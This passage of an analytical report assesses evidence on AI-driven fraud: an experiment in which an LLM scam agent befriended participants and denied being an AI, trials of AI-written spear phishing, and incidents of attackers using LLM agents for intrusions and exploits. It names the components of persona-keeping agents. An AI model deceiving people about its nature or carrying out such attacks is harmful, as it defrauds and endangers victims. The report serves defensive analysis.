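The result passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. That is quite possible, since some people will install any app they are asked to. But the difference on its own is only suggestive.

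The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game. The agent's character had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and now asked the participant to download and review it. The researchers told Greenberg that they used different requests because two identical ones would have made participants suspicious. That was sensible, but it means the experiment compares a favor with a recommendation as well as an agent with a human. Many people would ignore a friend's favorite game but spend five minutes helping with a friend's project. The researchers could have separated the two effects by swapping the requests for half the participants, so that the agent recommended the game and the human asked for the favor.

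It isn't clear that trust caused the installations either. Participants filled in the trust survey after the request, and someone who has just done a partner a favor may rate that partner more highly. The paper also compares only averages, so it doesn't show whether the people who trusted the agent most were the ones who installed its app.

Nobody had money at stake, and both partners had introduced themselves as part of a university study, which would reassure most people about a small request. Gressel and colleagues say explicitly that the 46 percent figure does not predict financial loss. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, uses the two percentages less carefully, citing them as direct evidence that generative AI "already outperforms human operators" at building trust and getting people to comply.

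### Better than which humans?

The human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training over two days, and did the texting as part of their regular work. They lacked a scammer's months of practice, and nobody was threatening them over missed quotas. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but the paper's description is more modest. Gressel and colleagues infer that a real syndicate would probably do better than these partners. If so, the agent's lead over real scammers would be smaller and might disappear. In their conclusion, the researchers claim only that language models "may match humans in building emotional trust," which is about as much as the evidence supports.

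Participants also talked to the agent much more, sending it between 70 and 80 percent of their messages. They may have preferred its company, but it was also easier to reach. It usually answered within minutes and could restart a conversation that had gone quiet. An employee working a shift would struggle to keep that up. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from more contact rather than better conversation. The distinction would matter little to a victim, since constant availability is one of the real advantages software has over human scammers.

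The daily minimum is a bigger problem for predicting real scams. Most people who get a message from a stranger ignore it or soon lose interest, but these participants had agreed to keep talking. The ten who dropped out for lack of time or interest might also have stopped replying to a real scammer. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test whether an agent would hold anyone's attention in the first exchanges.

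The researchers argue that their sample understates the danger because university volunteers know more about technology than most scam victims do. This is plausible, but the volunteers probably also had more trust in a stranger introduced by a university. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

The conversations took place in early 2025 with a Claude model that Anthropic told Greenberg is no longer available. Anthropic also said the results don't reflect its current safeguards. Newer models are more capable, so the experiment is probably better evidence of what an agent could do with a cooperative model than of what any particular company's product will do now.

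### A larger experiment on closeness

A German study supports the trust result with many more people. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 492 university students.

The first experiment involved 322 students, who each believed they were swapping answers with another student online. The researchers had actually prepared the partner's answers beforehand. Some came from real students, and the rest from PaLM 2, an older Google model, which had invented student characters and answered as them. Half of the participants exchanged small talk, while the others answered more personal questions. Afterwards, they rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

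On personal topics, participants felt closer to the AI characters than to the real students, with average scores of 4.48 and 3.85 (p = 0.028). In small talk, the real students scored higher, at 4.33 against 3.82, but that gap could be due to chance. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that humans would score higher overall, and by more on personal topics.

The researchers attribute this to the AI characters revealing more about themselves. The AI's answers contained more words referring to the self, to feelings and to other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The relationship was weak, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in closeness. Still, it makes sense that an invented student would reveal more, since no real person risks embarrassment.

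The German study helps with one of the doubts about the WhatsApp experiment, since it means the agent's lead there probably didn't come only from sending more messages. Every participant in Germany got the same number of answers from their partner. On personal topics, the AI characters came out ahead even though their answers weren't significantly longer than the students'. But nobody in the German study had a real conversation, because neither kind of partner could respond to what the participant had written.

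In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI. This lowered the average closeness score from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a person or an AI had written the answers. A scam agent therefore gains by hiding that it is an AI, but disclosure alone wouldn't stop people from growing attached.

Kleinert and colleagues also had participants play a game in which they could entrust real money to their partner. Nearly half gave the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the partners. So neither study shows whether people would trust an AI with more of their money.

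### Obvious afterwards

Greenberg reports that only one of the 22 WhatsApp participants worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Others had doubts, often because the agent seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the agent made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, people accepted a simple apology. The agent denied being an AI, as instructed.

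The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 answered correctly. If they had all been guessing, at least 20 would be right only about once in 16,500 tries, so the conversations must have contained clues.

Gressel and colleagues attribute the turnaround to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once you know it. They note that scam victims also often recognize the warning signs only later. Hindsight bias could make the answer feel obvious, but it doesn't explain why participants got it right. A simpler explanation is that they were answering an easier question.

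The same clues can be too weak to make a participant suspect that a partner is an AI, yet strong enough for the participant to tell which of two partners is probably the AI. As a made-up example, suppose the odd moments in a conversation were ten times as likely to come from an AI as from a person. A participant who started out thinking there was a 1 percent chance that this partner was an AI should, by Bayes' rule, raise that to about 9 percent, which is too low to justify an accusation. A participant who knows that exactly one of two partners is an AI starts at 50 percent, and the same odd moments raise that to about 91 percent.

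The question also contained a hint, because the message revealing the deception described the AI as "designed to build trust," and most participants probably trusted one partner more.

Knowing that an AI is present doesn't always help this much. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat with a human and an AI and decide which was the human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses conversations from a study by the same pair, describes a similar setup, with 284 participants, five-minute rounds and both chats side by side on the screen. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, reports that Jones and Bergen's judges mistook GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human in 73 percent of games. The same paper describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner. Players chatting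 with a bot identified it correctly only 60 percent of the time.

The studies used different models and different kinds of judges, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the most likely reason for the higher score on WhatsApp is that participants had a week of messages to look back on. A scam agent that talks for longer builds more trust but also leaves more evidence that could expose it.

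Vague warnings may therefore be more useful than they seem. In the example above, a warning that raised someone's initial suspicion from 1 to 10 percent would increase their final estimate from 9 to 53 percent. They still couldn't be sure, but they would have good reason to ask for proof before sending money.

### The same parts in a decoy and a scam agent

At the level of named parts, the agent that befriended the participants looks a lot like the decoys in the previous section.

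| Part | SANDMAN (decoy) | CHATTERBOX (decoy) | Scam agent built by Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | An office worker with a chosen personality | 37 potential victims | Two attentive friends, based on scam playbooks |
| Memory | Facts about the character, past activities and the current task | Conversation history, kept when the chat moves to another app | Summaries of earlier days, plus recent messages |
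| Timing | A planned working day | The persona's local time and daily routine | Daily online and offline hours |
| First contact | None: it isn't meant to talk to anyone | The scammer | The agent |
| Human approval | None described for individual actions, but it runs in isolation | First ten exchanges, then regular checks | None before sending, but staff read the chats twice a day |
| Purpose | Mislead intruders and learn how they work | Record scammers' methods and payment routes | Measure how much trust an agent can win |

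The memory and timing rows are alike because Spokoyny and colleagues, playing victims, and Gressel's team, playing a scammer, had to compensate for the same weaknesses in language models, such as their inability to track the time of day. Anyone who wants a chatbot to pass for a person over several days will have to deal with these weaknesses, whatever the purpose.

The personas have less in common than the table suggests. CHATTERBOX's victims didn't need to be enthusiastic because the scammers were, but the scam agent had to show enthusiasm itself. It asked about the participants' lives and remembered the answers, and it had to give people a reason to come back the next day. A scammer might well be suspicious of a decoy as attentive as Jairam, and few strangers would spend a week trying to befriend somebody as slow as Jason.

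The agents also respond differently to silence. CHATTERBOX never tries to revive a conversation after a scammer stops writing, a rule Spokoyny and colleagues chose to protect people who had contacted a persona by mistake. The scam agent has a re-engagement module, which checks whether the other person seemed open to more conversation and, if so, sends a friendly message. Scammers have more reason to follow up because they lose money when a target stops replying, while researchers running a decoy lose only some data.

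Some decoys do write first. Anansi and the email system in the previous section both contacted suspected scammers, but those targets came from reports of fraud. The important difference between these decoys and agents used against ordinary people is how the operator picks the targets, and the software for sending a first message doesn't show that.

### What the experiment supplied for free

The researchers recruited participants who had promised to reply every day, whereas a criminal would have to find people who would keep replying. The researchers also never had to use the participants' trust to get money from them.

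CHATTERBOX's records give some idea of how much work the first step takes. On average, about 128 scammer accounts contacted each persona in seven weeks. Many of the accounts were probably short-lived. Half of those that the team engaged with were less than about 60 days old, and half had no more than 18 followers. The accounts may have been so new because platforms keep removing scammers' accounts and the scammers keep opening new ones, but the data don't show the reason.

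Decoys also need accounts. Spokoyny and colleagues had to share eight WhatsApp accounts among all their personas and keep the social networks from banning their profiles. But a decoy that answers people who write to it presumably attracts fewer complaints than a scammer who writes to thousands of strangers, so its accounts should last longer.

To collect the money, a scammer also needs a believable investment site, somewhere to receive the payments, and a way to move the funds before anyone freezes them. The scam workers interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that senior staff take over at this stage, so an agent could do most of the talking while people carry out the theft. This would also make the agent harder to catch from its conversations alone, since they may contain nothing but friendly chat.

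Defensive and criminal agents differ more in their supervision than in their code. CHATTERBOX's operators end any conversation that doesn't look like a scam. SANDMAN's designers intend it only for isolated environments, and Newsham and colleagues advise against using it as a "virtual employee" on a real network. These limits protect outsiders from the decoy, but they also take staff time and restrict where the agents can run. A criminal has little reason to accept either burden.

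### Did attackers copy the decoys?

Similar components don't show that one project copied another. Gressel and colleagues took their personas from scammers' playbooks, and their reference list contains no research on decoy agents. They ran the conversations in early 2025, months before CHATTERBOX began its full deployment in July. SANDMAN builds on publicly available, general research into LLM agents, including simulations of people going about their day.

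Neither the three research teams nor Greenberg documents a criminal group copying a decoy design. That is only weak evidence that no group has done so, because criminals don't disclose their sources. The similarity between two academic teams' designs, which they apparently developed without using each other's work, is more informative. It suggests that a competent programmer who wants an agent to keep up a friendship can work out the main components without a paper about decoys. A less skilled criminal might gain more from published work, especially ready-made code.

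The experiment also suggests that an ordinary commercial model from early 2025, with some extra software around it, was believable enough to last a week with people who had no particular reason to be suspicious. A decoy design published later would give little extra help to a scammer targeting such people, though it might help more against targets who are already on guard.

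## How well does phishing written by AI agents work?

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, open an attachment or give up a password. Most of it goes out in bulk, with the same text for everyone, but spear phishing uses details about the recipient, such as their job or a current project. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also lists business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a trusted figure in an organization to trick its employees. A phishing email usually has to work in one reading, whereas the scam agent in the previous section had a week to win somebody's trust.

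In the largest field trial of AI-written spear phishing so far, about 10 percent of recipients clicked the link. The click rate was about 4 percent for bulk phishing and 24 percent for emails that a human expert wrote for each recipient. The AI-written emails cost about three cents each.

Personalizing phishing emails used to take a lot of work because somebody had to research each target. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) timed themselves doing this by hand for four targets and needed about 23 minutes of research and 10 minutes of writing for each. At that rate, a thousand targets would take one person about 14 working weeks, so the effort made sense only for valuable targets. Their software, which includes an LLM agent that searches the web, did the same job for about four cents a target.

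### Four ways to measure success

Researchers can measure how well phishing works by asking people how convincing a message looks, asking whether they would click, counting how many do, or finding out how many lose money or data. A message can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. A busy person may find an email convincing but ignore it, and a curious person may click and then close the page. Someone who gives away a password may lose nothing if the account requires more than a password. None of the studies below measured losses.

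Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) used the first two measures in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 working adults in the US about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write phishing emails from the answers. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. More personal ones added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. They rated each one from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open its link, investigate it, delete it or report it.

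Across 1,436 ratings, the average was 60.2, and participants chose to open the link 36.9 percent of the time. The most personal emails scored 7.6 points higher than the least personal ones, a modest gain of about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation. Participants chose the link 31.9 percent of the time for the least personal emails and 43.0 percent for the most personal, with no increase between the second and third levels of personalization.

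The 36.9 percent is not a click rate, because participants had just been told that the link was phishing when they chose whether to open it. It is hard to know what those who chose to open it meant. Some may have meant that the email would have fooled them on a busy day. The comparison between levels and the participants' explanations are more useful. About a third of their comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. Of 62 comments on the communication channel, 58 were negative, often because participants expected a real request of that kind to come by phone or through an internal system.

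*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports a stronger result. Half of the 70 participants read AI-written phishing emails based on strangers' public Instagram posts, and the other half read real phishing emails. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. Both groups also read ordinary office emails, which averaged 3.11 in the AI group and 2.83 in the other, so the AI phishing seemed slightly less suspicious than the ordinary emails shown with it.

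This probably overstates the advantage. The readers were not the people the emails targeted, so they couldn't notice a wrong detail, which was a common giveaway in the survey by Francia and colleagues. The real phishing came from a database of reported attacks, so it overrepresents phishing that somebody had caught.

### Counting clicks

In their 2024 field experiment, Heiding and colleagues sent each of 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, one of four kinds of email.

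| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The groups were too small to show that the software did as well as the experts, even though the percentages matched. With 14 clicks from 26 people, the true click rate could plausibly be from 35 to 71 percent. The experts also wrote a single email for people with a wide range of research interests, while the software wrote a new one for each person. A formatting error affected 11 of the experts' emails, and about eight of those recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

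The high rates are also partly due to how the volunteers were recruited. They had signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails," so they expected something like a personal email with a link. They had also stated their affiliation and field, which helped the software find the right person.

Older people clicked less often in a later study. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from seniors' groups in California. Twelve people (11 percent) clicked, a rate of 4.5 percent per email. The paper calls these people "compromised," but the link took them to a page explaining the study. The study didn't compare these emails with human-written phishing, so it doesn't show whether AI made them more effective.

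The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026), a trial with 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of their regular security training. Software searched the web for each email address, summarized what it found and wrote an email. It followed fixed steps, so it was simpler than a full LLM agent. For comparison, a senior security researcher used the same kind of public information to write personalized emails to 100 people, spending up to seven minutes on each. Everybody else received one of two bulk emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

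The paper concludes that AI personalization almost triples the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from a research institute involved in the study, puts the increase at 2.4 times. The true effect of personalization was probably smaller than either figure. Only employees with public information about them could receive a personalized email, while most of the bulk emails went to employees without any. Employees with public information also generally clicked more on the bulk emails.

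| Public information about the employee | AI-personalized email | Bulk email by AI | Bulk email by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Averaging the top three rows gives click rates of 10.4 percent for the personalized emails, 6.8 percent for the AI's bulk email and 4.9 percent for the human's. On this fairer comparison, personalized emails drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as the AI's bulk email and 2.1 times as many as the human's. These figures are still rough, because each bulk percentage in those rows is based on only about 100 people, and the emails differed in subject as well as in personal detail.

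The German software did worst against the employees it had the most information about, apparently because it paraphrased long profiles until few personal details were left. This seems to conflict with the survey by Francia and colleagues, in which the most detailed emails were the most convincing. The results may differ because the survey's participants had supplied a few accurate, relevant facts, while the software had to pick them out of web pages.

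The human expert got clicks from 24 of 99 people. Even allowing for the small sample, which puts the true rate between about 17 and 34 percent, the expert did better than the software. But Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on a single graphics card, and today's best models are far stronger. The researchers also warned everybody about phishing a week before the test. Both choices probably lowered the software's click rate. The university exempted the emails from its spam filter, which could have raised the rate, although the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

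### From a click to a loss

A phishing link often leads to a fake website that asks for a password. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Bissyande (2026) gave 40 models, working as coding agents, five attempts each to copy a website. Of the 37 models in the published results, 16 produced nothing that ran without further help. Another 17 made poor copies, scoring 31 percent or less for similarity to the original. The remaining four, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, scored from 54 to 100 percent.

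A score of 100 percent marks the closest copy in the study, which was not necessarily perfect. The copies were compared pixel by pixel, so a slightly shifted logo could lower the score even if a hurried visitor wouldn't notice it. Nobody tested the sites on people. The paper says in one place that no model refused and in another that two did. The experiment does show that some coding agents could reproduce a site's appearance by early 2026, so appearance is a poor guide to whether a site is real.

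How often a click ends in a loss remains the largest gap in the evidence. Heiding and colleagues looked for a credible estimate and found none, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale. They also took an industry estimate of $136 for each successful attack. The expected takings per email are then

click rate × share of clicks that pay × $136.

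With their 54 percent click rate, this gives $0.44 to $5.78 per email. Their estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on these borrowed figures. The 10 percent click rate from the German trial gives $0.08 to $1.07, which is still more than the three cents each email cost. The calculation leaves out the cost of building the software and the work of turning a click into money, so it shows only that writing the emails is unlikely to be the main expense.

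Defenders can also intervene after someone clicks a phishing link. One volunteer, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen about a recent real scam in which they nearly lost money before the bank declined the transaction.

### Defenses that work after a mistake

Czybik and colleagues advise organizations to assume that some people will click. They recommend limiting what any one account can reach and requiring multi-factor authentication, in which users need something besides a password to log in. Some types protect better than others. A code sent by text message helps, but someone who types a password into a fake site may type in the code as well.

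Passkeys and hardware security keys avoid this problem. The user's device or key holds a secret created for one website and uses it only to sign in at that site's address. A fake site has a different address, so it gets nothing it can use to sign in, even if the user can't tell it from the original. Coding agents are getting better at copying websites, but passkeys and security keys make those copies less useful for stealing sign-ins, provided the real site doesn't let people use a password or a code instead.

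A passkey can't protect an employee whose "boss" emails to ask for a bank transfer, because the scam doesn't need a fake sign-in page. The employee can check the request through a second channel, for example by calling the boss on a number from the company directory. A number in the email is no use for this, since the attacker may have supplied it. Francia and colleagues recommend training people to verify requests through known portals or contacts, and to treat personal details as claims to check. Many people already seem inclined to do so. When survey participants did not choose to open the link, they chose to investigate about half the time. None of these studies measured how many losses such checks prevent.

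### Help with sorting suspicious mail

Language models can also be used to detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which identified 97 percent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms on the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent, which would make a filter unusable in an ordinary inbox. GPT-4o, given the same task, caught only 15 percent of the AI-written emails from the field experiment.

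Organizations also ask employees to report suspicious emails. Security analysts then sort through the reported emails, most of which turn out to be harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that does a first sort of these emails. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. One group worked without the agent, one saw its verdicts and explanations, and one received emails in the order the agent had chosen but did not know that an AI was involved. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

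In the product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono estimated from the analysts' answers that they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute this way as analysts without the agent. This estimate assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails Bono drew from. If the agent caught only 80 percent of malicious emails and was right about 80 percent of those it flagged, analysts would find 3.1 times as many. Most of the gain came from having fewer harmless emails to read.

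To study the agent's mistakes, Bono had to create some by reversing its verdicts. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for analysts who judged the same kind of email without the agent. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict erred about as often as those without the agent, so they did not seem to trust it blindly in those cases.

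Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent close harmless-looking emails by itself, since analysts tend to agree with it anyway. But analysts who see the agent's verdicts still catch 54 percent of the malicious emails it misses, and nobody would catch those emails if the agent closed them. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent misses 24. Analysts would catch about 13 of those if they saw its verdicts and about 20 if they didn't, but they would have to read almost 900 more emails. A sensible compromise might be to have analysts check a sample of the closed emails without seeing the verdict.

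The agent also depends on employees reporting suspicious emails. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants chose to report about 25 percent of the least personal emails and about 16 percent of the most personal ones.

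## What have criminals and state groups been seen doing?

The evidence on how criminals use language models comes from people who have left scam operations, AI companies that review their own users' requests, and investigators who examine break-ins. It points to two separate trends. Scammers use language models every day to pass for somebody else, but a person still runs each conversation. Intruders have started handing whole stages of a break-in to LLM agents, which attack computers and have little need to talk to anybody. None of the investigators below describes a criminal agent that kept up a relationship by itself, as Jairam and Ananya did in the WhatsApp experiment.

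### Inside the scam compounds

Besides its WhatsApp experiment, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* includes interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the region. They took notes instead of recording the interviews to keep people safe.

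From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in this period said their operation used ChatGPT every day. Workers had it polish rough drafts, translate messages and write replies based on the conversation so far. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Scammers also routinely made brief video calls with a swapped face to reassure doubtful targets, so they could already make the kind of call CHATTERBOX had to avoid.

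Fewer than 35 percent described anything closer to automation. Some compounds used models to vary their opening messages, and some were testing whether one worker could answer several targets at once with generated replies. The researchers had heard of groups automating first contact, but nobody told them of software that handled the whole trust-building stage. A person still read the incoming messages and decided what to send, so ChatGPT was a writing aid in these compounds rather than a scam agent.

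The finding on ChatGPT is probably sound. All 34 insiders used it, which in a random sample would imply that at least 92 percent of such insiders did. The sample wasn't random, and several of the 34 may have come from the same compound, but only an unusual bias would produce this result if use were rare.

The absence of full automation is less certain. Most of the interviewees were workers who had escaped or left, and an operation that had replaced its workers with software would have hardly anyone to interview. Interviews are therefore a good way to learn how scam workers use AI, but they could easily miss fully automated scams.

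### What the 87 percent means

The paper's abstract describes 87 percent of scam labor as conversational work "readily susceptible to automation." This figure refers to work that could be automated, not to scam jobs that AI has already taken over.

The 87 percent figure comes from one division, with about 300 staff, of a compound in Myanmar. The researchers reconstructed the division's structure from insiders' accounts, including floor plans that trafficking survivors drew, and from staffing data that the compound's human resources staff confirmed. About 260 people found targets and chatted with them. The other 40 or so managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology. So 87 percent is closer to an upper limit on the share of jobs in that division that a conversational agent could replace.

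Insiders said that cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. This seems inconsistent with how little CHATTERBOX's language model cost to run, but a syndicate would also need engineers to maintain the system and new accounts whenever a provider closed the old ones. I still don't expect cost to hold scammers back for long.

The researchers go further and call full automation inevitable, since models are getting cheaper and police are raiding more compounds. They make an exception for the last stage, getting the money, because syndicates trust only their most skilled people with it. The interviews don't support a claim as strong as "inevitable". Managers with a captive workforce and a script that works have little reason to automate until something forces them to, although enough raids might.

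### The view from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes much the same routine. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to be in Cambodia. Their users mostly used ChatGPT to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes they asked for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman and supplied her job, education and hobbies, which usually included some investing.

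The scammers also used the model to write public comments under strangers' posts. The targets were typically men over 40, often in medical professions, and the most common subject was golf. Some of the posts were years old, and some of the comments got no response. Several targets recognized the scam and said so, or told the scammers to leave them alone. Other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, so OpenAI inferred that some victims had probably lost money, but it could not see whether anybody paid.

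Meta separately found related activity on its platform and traced it to what looked like a new scam compound. The interviews with workers about what they did and OpenAI's records of what users typed are different kinds of evidence that also support each other.

Neither shows how much more the scammers earned by using a language model. The model probably helped most with translation. A Chinese-speaking worker who once could approach only Chinese speakers, or had to rely on clumsy translations, can now chat with a surgeon in Osaka. This gives scammers more potential victims but doesn't make any one conversation more persuasive.

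### False recruiters and false employees

State groups impersonate people too, usually to get into a particular organization. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes "rapport-building phishing," in which attackers use a model to keep up a believable conversation before they send anything harmful.

An Iranian state group gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to respond. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to research defense and cybersecurity companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. A real recruiter would ask for the same information, and Google notes that such requests are hard to tell from ordinary professional research.

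Google could sometimes connect the requests to an attack. One unidentified group used Gemini to look for particular email accounts, and Google soon saw it send phishing emails to all of them. A Chinese group compiled information about people in Pakistan and later included similar targets in a campaign, but Google saw no attack that followed directly from the research. In all these cases people ran the operation and used the model for desk work. Google concluded in February that no state group had yet gained a breakthrough capability from AI.

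North Korea also has IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and much of their pay goes to the state. Unlike SANDMAN's clerk, these invented employees have real workers behind them. A language model can help by writing the application, correcting the worker's English and doing some of the work.

But the worker still has to collect a salary, and usually a company laptop, which gives an employer something to check. A request to send the laptop to an unexpected address is worth asking about. It also helps to meet the candidate in person at least once, compare their face with an identity document, and call former employers on numbers that the candidate didn't supply. Employers need to repeat some checks after hiring, because the person who passed the interview may not be the one doing the job.

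### From fixed questions to whole stages of an attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes the first malware that Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. A Russian state group used it against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. It sent prompts to a model to get commands for collecting documents and details about the computer, then ran whatever came back. People had written the program and its prompts in advance, so the model had few decisions to make. Google's analysts examined the malware, and Ukraine's national response team also reported it. Two of the five AI-assisted programs in the report were still experiments.

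Anthropic reported a much bigger role for AI that month. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, a Chinese state-backed group used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies around the world and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the campaign, while people stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each attempt.

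That percentage depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose an attack takes a thousand small steps and a person handles only five, including deciding which company to attack and whether to steal its data. The agent carried out 99.5 percent of the steps, but the person may have done most of the important work. The four to six interventions are more informative because they show that the attackers neither typed every command nor left the agent alone.

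In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one bypassed a second login check, though the attacker needed a valid password first. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once. Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped them.

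Google based its conclusion on the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score that a model had apparently invented. This is decent evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also points to the type of flaw, a contradiction in the program's logic. Language models are fairly good at noticing those, while conventional scanners tend to miss them.

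In the same report, Google describes a suspected Chinese group that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. The agents looked for weaknesses, checked them and chose their own next steps. Google does not say that the group got into either company's systems.

By September, agents had done more damage. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud systems, then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and some written instructions. The resulting agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the credentials belonged to third parties and that the agents fixed technical problems without help. Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, traced the campaign. The attacker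 had chosen the goal, and Google said at the time that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. Its software compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and use of flaws "without a human in the loop." The server also held data stolen from victims.

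People were still involved in the operation. Somebody built the system, and it seems to have focused mainly on French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that somebody chose them. A note in its settings described it as a "pilot." It also relied on flaws that already had a fix, so a website with the update installed would have been safe from that exploit.

The step from fixed questions to this system took about a year. But Google's reports highlight firsts, so they show what the most adventurous attackers can do rather than what a typical attack looks like.

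### A security tool that attackers took over

Some of the agents used in recent attacks come from a product made for legitimate use. Companies pay security testers to break into their networks, and in July 2026 a developer released an open-source agent that automates much of that work. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that attackers were abusing it within weeks.

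JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November FBI alert about the tool. Attackers used it to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, a compromise of a cloud-backup service led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also warned that the tool lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

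The developer took the code down in October, but copies and a paid version remained available. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 control panels for the tool visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 percent of them first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the count still shows that the takedown did little to stop the tool's spread.

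This is the best-documented case of criminals adopting a published dual-use agent, and it should worry anyone who assumes that criminals don't read what defenders publish. It applies only partly to decoys. The testing tool carries out most of an intrusion, so an attacker can use it almost as it is. A decoy persona covers only the conversation, and scam workers already get help with that from ChatGPT. Finished code that does the attacker's whole job probably deserves more caution than a paper describing how to keep a persona consistent.

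US agencies have since seen more attacks of this kind. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a December 5 notice, describes "largely automated" attacks since at least October on organizations around the world, including governments and police. The FBI uses "Super Intelligence" as a label for AI and doesn't claim that the attackers have systems smarter than people. The notice draws on reports from victims and the FBI's own investigations. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA, the US agency that helps protect government and critical infrastructure networks, says it has responded to "numerous" such incidents across federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators.

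In September, Spain's data protection agency announced its first case of an attack by an AI agent, which it learned of through a breach notification. *Proteção de Dados espanhola recebeu primeiro alerta sobre um ataque* (Rocha, 2026) reports that the agent altered data and accessed invoices. *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (Qué!, 2026) notes that nobody had confirmed which company was involved or identified the model. Outsiders have no way to judge how much the agent did by itself.

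### What the investigators can't see

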